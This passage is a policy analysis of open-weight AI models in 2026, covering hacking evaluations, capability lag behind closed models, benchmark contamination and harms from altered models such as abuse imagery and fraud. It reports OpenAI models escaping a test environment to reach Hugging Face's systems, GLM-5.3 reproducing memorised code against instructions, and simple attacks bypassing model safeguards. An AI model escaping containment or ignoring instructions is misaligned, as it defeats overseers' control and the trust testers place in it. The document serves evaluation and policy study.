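Competition makes all of this harder. Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, partly because any safeguard will resist only so much tampering. Developers have similarly limited incentives to test. A developer bears the losses from delaying a release, while the benefits of a safer release go mostly to other people. If the developer also publishes a worrying result, it may look worse than a rival that never ran the test.

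The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The exclusion would cover American models from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI, as well as the Chinese models that many American companies use. The European Union requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, including openly licensed ones.

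### The case against requiring more

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the American exclusion. It argues that a review before release works well for a closed model because the developer controls the model, its safeguards and when customers get access. An open-weight model "begins a different life once published", so officials would learn much less from a review of the original. The article also points out that recent incidents involved closed models, including one in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

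The point about incidents is a fair argument against treating closed models as the safe option. The first argument is weaker. A test of the original model reveals little about its derivatives, but a reviewer with the weights could make some derivatives and test those. Doing the review after publication wouldn't have the same effect, because the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open-weight models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. If so, the rules might not reduce the number of dangerous models available, since Americans could download foreign ones instead. This objection is stronger against restrictions on release than against testing, because a test that costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars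 is unlikely to decide which country leads.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues most directly that openness improves testing. It says that open weights let many researchers and developers examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and build safeguards. It also says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Casper and colleagues offer evidence for part of this argument. They note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, and some of that work requires access to a model's internals that companies seldom give to outsiders.

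However, most of this outside testing starts after publication. It can warn users and improve the next model, but it can't inform the decision to release the current one. Tse and colleagues, who are sympathetic to open release, add that the benefit depends on whether outsiders have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open-weight models also don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and put legal or technical obstacles in the way of people who test their safeguards.

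## What have outside evaluators found in open-weight models?

Government institutes, security companies, a research group and a rival developer published tests of leading open-weight models in 2026. Nearly all the tests were about hacking. The best open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models had done four to seven months earlier, and they rarely refused to attack a simulated target.

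### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the most likely leaders among open-weight models. It gave them 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight suit someone with ten or more years of security experience.

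GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In AISI's unpublished tests, open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. AISI also ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the closest closed models were the same. This check is useful because a small token budget can hide the abilities of newer models.

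The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even at release. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was bad at sustaining a long plan. The difference matters for altered versions because better agent software might fix poor planning without any change to the weights. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing in his newsletter Import AI (2026), took the wider gap as a sign that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed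 models, so Clark has an interest in that conclusion, but Irregular later reached a similar view about long tasks.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, although tokens from the open-weight models were much cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, an independent hacking evaluation, notes that the limit in most real use is cost rather than a fixed number of tokens. For the price of one Opus run, someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Extra attempts help less if a model keeps making the same mistake, but a comparison at equal cost would probably show a smaller gap between the open-weight and closed models.

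### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 steps, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

The agencies also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a copy of V8 with the flaw and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark checks for 16 capabilities, from crashing the program to running any code on the target (arbitrary code execution).

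*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. The testing agencies had switched off the safeguards around the US models, so these figures compare what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

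Distillation may explain part of this gap, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, it would have had few examples of advanced hacking to learn from in them, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. Kimi K3 could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks and still be much worse at building exploits. This explanation is plausible but untested. It also can't be a lasting limit on open-weight models, since GLM-5.3 did far better on ExploitBench a few weeks later.

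The security company Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in a harder set, which involved open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Irregular thinks the best closed models are ahead mainly because they work more reliably over long tasks, and less because they know more about security.

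### GLM-5.3

On September 17, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, CAISI published an assessment that found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its own tests on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In those tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits, as Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish, about five months before it published the tests.

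Anthropic also tried some simple attacks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. These attacks worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they say defenders can use the model too.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so a finding that an open rival is dangerous helps its business. Its claim about GLM-5.3's ability is still fairly well supported, because CAISI, Irregular and a Japanese institute all reported strong results with their own tests. Anthropic's claim that Claude resisted every attack depends more on trusting the company, which was testing its own product. Comparing how well the two models resist attacks also matters less for anyone who downloads GLM-5.3, since they can remove its refusals instead of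 looking for a prompt that gets around them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute almost concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse at building exploits than GLM-5.2. On October 2 it had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where the newer model scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

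The institute changed three settings and retested both GLM models. The test software now sent the model its own earlier reasoning at each step, kept that reasoning in the context, and explicitly turned on reasoning mode. The figures for Opus 4.8 are from a run the institute included for comparison.

| Model | Average score (of 16) | Flaws where it reached the highest level (of 41) |
| --- | --- | --- |
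| GLM-5.3, original settings | 0.61 | not reported |
| GLM-5.3, new settings | 8.34 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, new settings | 3.37 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |

The same weights scored almost 14 times as high after a change in the test software. If the institute had trusted its first result, it would have reported that Z.ai's newer model was much worse at hacking than the old one. The institute doesn't know which of the three settings mattered most because it changed them all at once. The retest of GLM-5.3 would cost an ordinary user an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw.

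An institute that uses the wrong settings can miss an ability even in an unaltered model, but comparing results with other testers can help catch such errors. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 was about 8.70, close to the Japanese result. CAISI's was about 9.8, but CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and kept the best one. According to the model card, Z.ai combined results across three "revisions" of each task, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

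The Japanese institute warned against reading too much into the benchmark. The tests ran V8 by itself, without a full browser's other protections, and the model's training data may have included fixes or exploits for these known flaws.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is more realistic in one respect, because the model worked from information that real attackers can get. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in the code before users receive the update, so attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

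In results released at the end of October, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In those three, the model used its initial access to reach internal services and coordinated work across several machines.

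Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it memorized, but that doesn't work on unfamiliar code, so results like these can overstate its ability to find new flaws. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this reliance may not affect the gap between open and closed models much.

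### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched the best closed models of June 2026 on three new simulated networks.

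*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results below, which come from tests on three networks. The first was a small company's network, with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. The model started inside it and had to complete a 23-step attack. In the second test, the model started outside the network with no passwords and one vulnerable website to target. The third network had no planted route in, and security reviewers knew of none.

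| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start inside | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Start outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the results can't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better than Mythos 5. Failing all 12 attempts on the third network also doesn't prove that a model can't break into it, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 12 about 28% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved that network in every completed run, so the best closed models are clearly still ahead.

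Each successful Kimi run cost around $42. If failed runs cost about the same, a successful attack from outside would cost around $420 on average, much less than hiring a person to do it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks. Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability, but it's hard to tell how much effect this had, because nobody has published a comparison with the model before the reduction. AISI also didn't test exploit-building, which Moonshot may have reduced more than the skills needed to move through a network. The tests again had no human defenders, and AISI didn't penalise the models for setting off alarms.

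### How evaluators measure the lag

Capability lag is the time it takes an open-weight model to match what a closed model could already do. For a given test score s, an evaluator can calculate it as

lag(s) = date an open-weight model first reached s − date a closed model first reached s

If a closed model first got half of a test right in January and an open-weight model first did so in July, the lag at that score is six months. Most evaluators don't test every model, so they often find the closed model with the most similar results and count the months between the two releases. They can also combine many tests into one ability score, as CAISI and Epoch AI do, and find when the best closed models had the same score.

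| Published | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | almost 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | about 6 |
| Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
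| Faisal, on AISI's December tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | about 4.5 |

These estimates are close enough to be useful, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI's figure fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in July 2026 and then stayed about the same. Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A difference of a month or two can easily come from the choice of tests or from which closed model has the nearest score.

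The length of the lag also depends on which release date is used. The figure of four and a half months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the time between the release of Mythos 5 and Moonshot's announcement in October. Nobody outside the company could alter the weights until November, so the lag was longer for anyone who wanted to alter them.

The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the best closed models gain 50 points a month on CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model six months behind is then 300 points behind, and the closed model's odds of solving a task are 5.6 times as high. If progress speeds up to 100 points a month, a six-month lag means 600 points, and the odds are 32 times as high. Faster progress in closed models also means bigger jumps in open models six months later. This is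 roughly what happened in 2026, when the lag didn't change much and the large jumps that AISI saw in closed models that spring reached open-weight models by the end of the year.

All these estimates describe past progress. In July, AISI said it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's results suggest that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had nearly done so by September, at least at building exploits. AISI now expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

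### Public and private benchmarks

Open-weight models tend to score closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI tested it on PortBench, its own private benchmark that outside developers could not have trained on, and found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI scored the same models on PortBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark of software problems:

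| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 was less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 36 points behind on the private one. The public gap could be smaller partly because models bunch together near the top of an easy test. But the gap is still much larger on the private benchmark after converting the scores to odds, with GPT-5.5's odds about 5 times GLM-5.2's, compared with about 1.4 times on the public one.

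The most likely explanation is that developers train on public tests or very similar tasks. This can happen without cheating, because test questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data. Closed models benefit from this too, so it would widen the gap on private tests only if developers of open-weight models do it more or have less varied data of other kinds. The two benchmarks also test different skills. PortBench requires a model to rewrite whole programs in another language, and GLM-5.2 may simply be bad at this.

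A private test can also make the gap look too big. An evaluator who doesn't want to send secret questions to a Chinese company may use a copy of the model run by another company, which could have subtle faults that lower its score. CAISI avoided this risk by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Open-weight models can trail closed models by a wide margin even on public benchmarks. On ExploitBench, which is public, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. A benchmark's difficulty probably matters as well as its secrecy, because a test that every good model passes can't show how far one lags behind another.

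### What these tests leave out

There is much less outside evidence on biology than on hacking. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, it answered more often and in more detail than US models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers, not how much it could help someone make a weapon. SecureBio's 2025 tests of gpt-oss did measure ability, but newer open-weight models have since overtaken gpt-oss. A lag of four to seven months in hacking is weak evidence about the lag in biology, because developers may use different training data for biology and reinforcement learning is harder to automate there.

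Tests in other languages are scarce too. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in Chinese, English, Spanish and Arabic, but those tests measured political censorship. It found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in the other three languages. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot with the language of the question, which is a good reason to run safety tests in several languages.

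The joint UK and US test of Kimi K3 is the main example of countries working together to test a leading open-weight model. The international network of institutes published its latest joint exercise before any of the models in this section came out.

Evaluators also focus on the models that seem likely to be the best, which is why AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. That makes sense for measuring the lag, but it leaves out the models people modify most. None of these evaluations was designed to assess Qwen, which has more derivatives on Hugging Face than any other family.

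CAISI, Irregular and AISI all tested models as their developers released them. Removing refusals would probably have changed the results of the exploit-building and simulated-network tests very little, because the models hardly ever refused those tasks. It would matter more for openly malicious hacking requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused. The evaluators also didn't report training the models further on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or making much effort to find the best tools and prompts. If open-weight models would gain more from such work than closed models have already gained from their developers' efforts, the true lag is shorter than the table suggests.

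Testing models separately can also miss capabilities that come from combining them. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was not a real advance over existing open-weight models by itself, but was one when used together with GLM-5.1.

### Do many testers find more than a few?

Supporters of open release argue that these gaps are a reason to publish weights. A central evaluator has limited staff, a fixed set of tests and its own blind spots. Once the weights are public, anyone can look for abilities the evaluator missed, including by altering the model.

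At least five outside organisations reported on GLM-5.3 in the nine weeks after Z.ai published its weights. Anthropic measured how easily people could get around its safeguards, Epoch AI built Firefox exploits with it, and Irregular found how much it relied on memorised code. These organisations didn't need Z.ai's permission to test the model or publish their results, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, evaluated GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

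Some simple probability shows why numbers could matter. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each group that examines the model has a 10% chance of finding it. One group will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of n groups finds it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 20 groups, that is 88%.

This calculation assumes that the groups test for different things. CAISI, Z.ai and the Japanese institute all tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws in V8, so they learned much less about other kinds of hacking than they would have from three different benchmarks. Adding public testers also doesn't help find abilities that depend on secret data. If half of a model's dangerous abilities depend on such data, public testers would find at most half of them, however many testers there were.

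Outside testers also focus on well-known models. A new model from Z.ai or Moonshot gets several evaluations within weeks, while most of the 151,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face have probably never had one. Most of the important findings so far have come from well-funded institutes and companies rather than volunteers. That may change, since the Japanese institute's full benchmark run on GLM-5.3 would cost less than $700, but biology tests need experts and sometimes a laboratory.

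Closed models can also have many testers, since their developers can invite outsiders and pay for reports of faults, and anyone with an account can send prompts. But the developer decides who gets deeper access, and outsiders usually can't study the weights. Open weights make it easier to find abilities that appear only after someone alters a model, although few of the outside evaluations in 2026 took advantage of this.

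### Finding out after release

The main reply is that outsiders mostly find dangerous capabilities too late for the developer to withdraw the model. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 results 20 days after the weights were released, and AISI published its Kimi K3.1 Pro results the month after that model's release. By then, anyone could have downloaded a copy. Attackers can also probe the weights, and they don't have to disclose what they find.

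Discovering a model's hacking ability late can still be very useful. Firefox's developers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. The Japanese institute suggests that companies use results like its own to decide which flaws to patch first. When a model has built a working exploit, a company would check whether it uses the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has installed the patch. The institute hasn't tested whether this works better than existing ways of setting priorities.

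Testing closed models also gives defenders some warning. If open-weight models are about five months behind, a test of today's best closed model roughly predicts what anyone will be able to download next spring. AISI calls this gap a window for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used it to let selected organisations search important software with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

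This works much less well for biology. A company can patch a browser in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Late discovery is also least useful when an ability first appears in an altered open-weight model, because nobody will have seen it in a closed model beforehand.

Outside evaluators can sometimes test a model while the developer can still cancel the release, as in the joint UK and US test of Kimi K3. They can send prompts and connect tools at that stage, but they can't find out what fine-tuning would add unless the developer also lets them train the model.

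## What harm has been traced to altered models, and would it have happened anyway?

The best evidence of harm from altered open-weight models concerns child sexual abuse material, which offenders make with modified image and video generators. There is also evidence that people build and share altered models for fraud and hacking, but very little that connects a specific model to a particular victim. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence so far consists of tests and scenarios.

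### Child sexual abuse material

The most detailed account is *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to view child sexual abuse material so that they can get it removed. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of the videos were in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

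These totals cover every kind of AI tool, but the foundation finds that offenders prefer open models, which run offline without moderation and are easy to fine-tune. Low-rank fine-tuning needs only a small set of pictures and an ordinary computer. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, and others those of child actors or young athletes. Offenders still share models that they trained on images of one survivor's abuse as a young child, although she is now in her twenties.

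Casper and colleagues also conclude that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making this material. They cite the foundation's earlier work and an academic study by Hawkins and colleagues (2025).

Some of this harm would have happened without open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined a related problem, sexual images made of people without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make them, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images of women. But fine-tuned open models could depict a chosen person and were much easier for non-experts to use. The researchers concluded that open models added considerable risk.

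Closed models also seem to be a poor substitute for some offenders who use AI to make child abuse material. On some dark-web forums, offenders warn each other against cloud-based models, or ban people who try to use them, because a company could trace the activity.

It is harder to say how much of the rise in videos came from open models. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the Internet Watch Foundation notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, which fits the timing of the rise. But it cautions that the count depends on what the public reports and where analysts look. The true total is probably much higher, since analysts can't see files on offline machines or in encrypted chats.

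Developers could have foreseen this harm. A generator that has learned about both children and sexual acts can combine the two unless a safeguard prevents it. The foundation also published its first warning in October 2023. Yet Casper and colleagues surveyed six image and video generators and found that none of their developers had reported testing altered versions.

Outside evaluators also faced a legal barrier, because making these images is a crime in the UK. The government has since moved to let designated bodies test models, a step the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. Evaluators could still have tested part of the ability legally by fine-tuning a model on photographs of a consenting adult and checking how well it reproduced the adult's face.

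### Fraud and hacking

Casper and colleagues cite research by Simonovich (2025) that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, gives the example of Xanthorox, an AI tool that appeared on dark-web forums in early 2025. Its makers built it for cyberattacks and to run on private servers.

A tool's existence is weak evidence of harm, though, because sellers have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do. Kapoor and colleagues looked at dark-web advertisements for AI hacking tools in 2024 and couldn't tell whether the products relied on open models. They add that email filters can catch scam messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

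The most prominent AI break-ins of summer 2026 weren't criminal attacks. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) lists similar disclosures by Anthropic and by independent security researchers. The researchers' case involved the open-weight model Kimi K3. These incidents are evidence that models can threaten real systems, but not that anyone has altered an open-weight model to attack a victim.

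Hacking ability was foreseeable, and central evaluators test for it more than for anything else. De Gregorio notes that DeepSeek R1 scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of offensive hacking knowledge from MITRE, an American research organisation. But apart from OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, few evaluations covered altered models, and hardly any measured how much a model would help with fraud.

### Terrorism and biological or chemical weapons

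*Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which the perpetrators got practical help from AI. These involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures aren't limited to open-weight models, and the attackers might have killed as many people without AI.

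The organisation also tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests for help with terrorism. Overall, the models refused 57% of the requests outright. Two versions without safety training complied with 89% and 100%.

The testers compared the models' answers with the results of equivalent web searches, because a common objection is that people can find the same information with a search engine. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. This is good evidence that some models offer more than a search engine, but the testers didn't measure whether anyone could carry out the instructions.

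Findings on biological weapons have changed over time. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models didn't make the information needed for an attack significantly easier to access than the internet already did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND study in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey found that current models could guide users through technical processes required to develop a biological weapon.

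These findings don't necessarily conflict, because models improved a lot in between and finding information is different from getting help with a procedure. But the RAND finding concerns AI models in general, so it doesn't show how much open weights add.

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues imagine that a cyber, biological or chemical attack has taken place and consider how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They describe two hypothetical scenarios and make nine predictions. The predictions are more useful than a general warning because later events can prove them wrong, but they aren't evidence of harm that has already happened.

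Experts disagree about how much AI will change terrorism. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Lopez Conte (2026) sees a growing risk from open models spreading among malicious groups and thinks policy hasn't kept up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

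Developers and governments foresaw the biological danger well before any attack, and many developers test for it. OpenAI and SecureBio's tests of altered versions of gpt-oss are the main public example of a central evaluator also checking what someone could do with a model's weights. Terrorism gets less attention. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, CAISI's testing agreements cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, but nobody appears to be planning systematic tests of how models respond to would-be terrorists.

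### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account with its developer, who gets no record of what they ask. Investigators of an attack may find malicious code or a scam message, but often nothing that identifies the model behind it. An image file's metadata sometimes names the model that generated it, but offenders can remove it. De Gregorio adds that attackers can disable watermarks. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

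Even when investigators trace harm to an altered model, the public may not hear about it for a long time. Court cases concern what people did months or years earlier, and only a fraction of cases reach court.

A simple calculation shows how much a lack of reports can tell us. Suppose investigators trace a share q of all attacks that use an open-weight model back to that model. If n such attacks have happened and the cases are independent, the chance that investigators have traced none of them is

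(1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack has a 5% chance of being traced to an altered model, there is a 36% chance that 20 attacks would all go untraced, but only a 0.6% chance that 100 would. A lack of reports would then be weak evidence against 20 attacks and strong evidence against 100. If the chance of tracing each attack is only 1%, there is a 37% chance that even 100 attacks would all go untraced. Nobody knows the real chance of tracing an attack, but it is probably lower for careful attackers.

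How much a lack of reports tells us also depends on the type of harm. People would notice a biological attack that killed thousands, so the lack of reports is good evidence that none has happened, but they might not notice that a gang has started writing better scam messages.

Incident counts can also make open models look safer than closed ones. The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its logs, so cases involving closed models are more likely to be discovered. This weakens the Washington Examiner's argument that recent incidents involved closed models.

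### Estimating marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can observe what would have happened without open models, so people have to estimate how much harm the models added. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for doing this. They used the steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that open models add risk.

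GLM-5.3 is a good current test of the method. Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits.

An evaluator first specifies who might do what, and with which resources. Suppose a criminal group with some technical skill and several thousand dollars runs its own copy of GLM-5.3. The group uses the model to build exploits from newly published security fixes, then attacks people who haven't installed those fixes yet.

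Criminals exploited unpatched software long before language models existed, and free tools such as Metasploit already help them do it. They could also have used GLM-5.2, but it is much worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Some closed models are better than GLM-5.3, but their developers can block requests and ban accounts.

Companies use several layers of protection, so a single exploit often isn't enough to take over a network. Many also pay people who report flaws, but those payments don't protect someone who hasn't installed the fix.

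**Evidence of added risk.** A small criminal group could afford what Epoch AI spent on each exploit, and Anthropic's tests point to a significant increase in what attackers can do. But all of this evidence comes from tests, so it is much better evidence of what attackers can do than of how many victims there are.

Defenders can use the model too. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Software makers can also deliver updates faster. But more scanning leads to more published fixes, and attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix and exploit it on systems where users haven't installed the fix.

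In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding as low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The assumption about access still holds for organisations that could use Mythos Preview, but it is doubtful for a small company with no security staff. The GLM-5.3 case also depends on the assumptions that the criminals can get suitable hardware and that removing the model's refusals doesn't make it much worse at hacking.

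On this evidence, GLM-5.3 probably added a moderate risk for people who install updates late and much less for people who install them immediately. The added risk is larger if criminals would otherwise have used GLM-5.2 than if they could easily have misused the best closed models.

### Small additions and a rising baseline

Wallace and colleagues warned that many small improvements in open models can add up to a large one. The same is true of risk. If Rₙ is the total risk after release n, each release adds Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, and N releases together add

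(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_N − R_N₋₁) = R_N − R₀

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year and each new model raises the number by 5%. The first release adds 50 attacks, which its developer might reasonably call a small increase. After ten releases there are about 1,629 attacks a year, although no single release added more than 78. CSIS's prediction of a cumulative effect is therefore less reassuring for a series of releases than for a single one.

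The baseline also rises when closed models and other tools improve. A developer could wait six months, publish the same weights and truthfully report a lower marginal risk, even though the model would be just as dangerous. If every developer compares its model with everyone else's latest release, they can all conclude that they are adding very little risk.

If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm, however high the total risk has become. One more ordinary image generator may add little to the risk of child abuse images, because offenders already have others that nobody can withdraw. The open video models of 2025 probably added much more, because they gave offenders a new capability. Defences can also improve, so the total risk doesn't have to keep rising.

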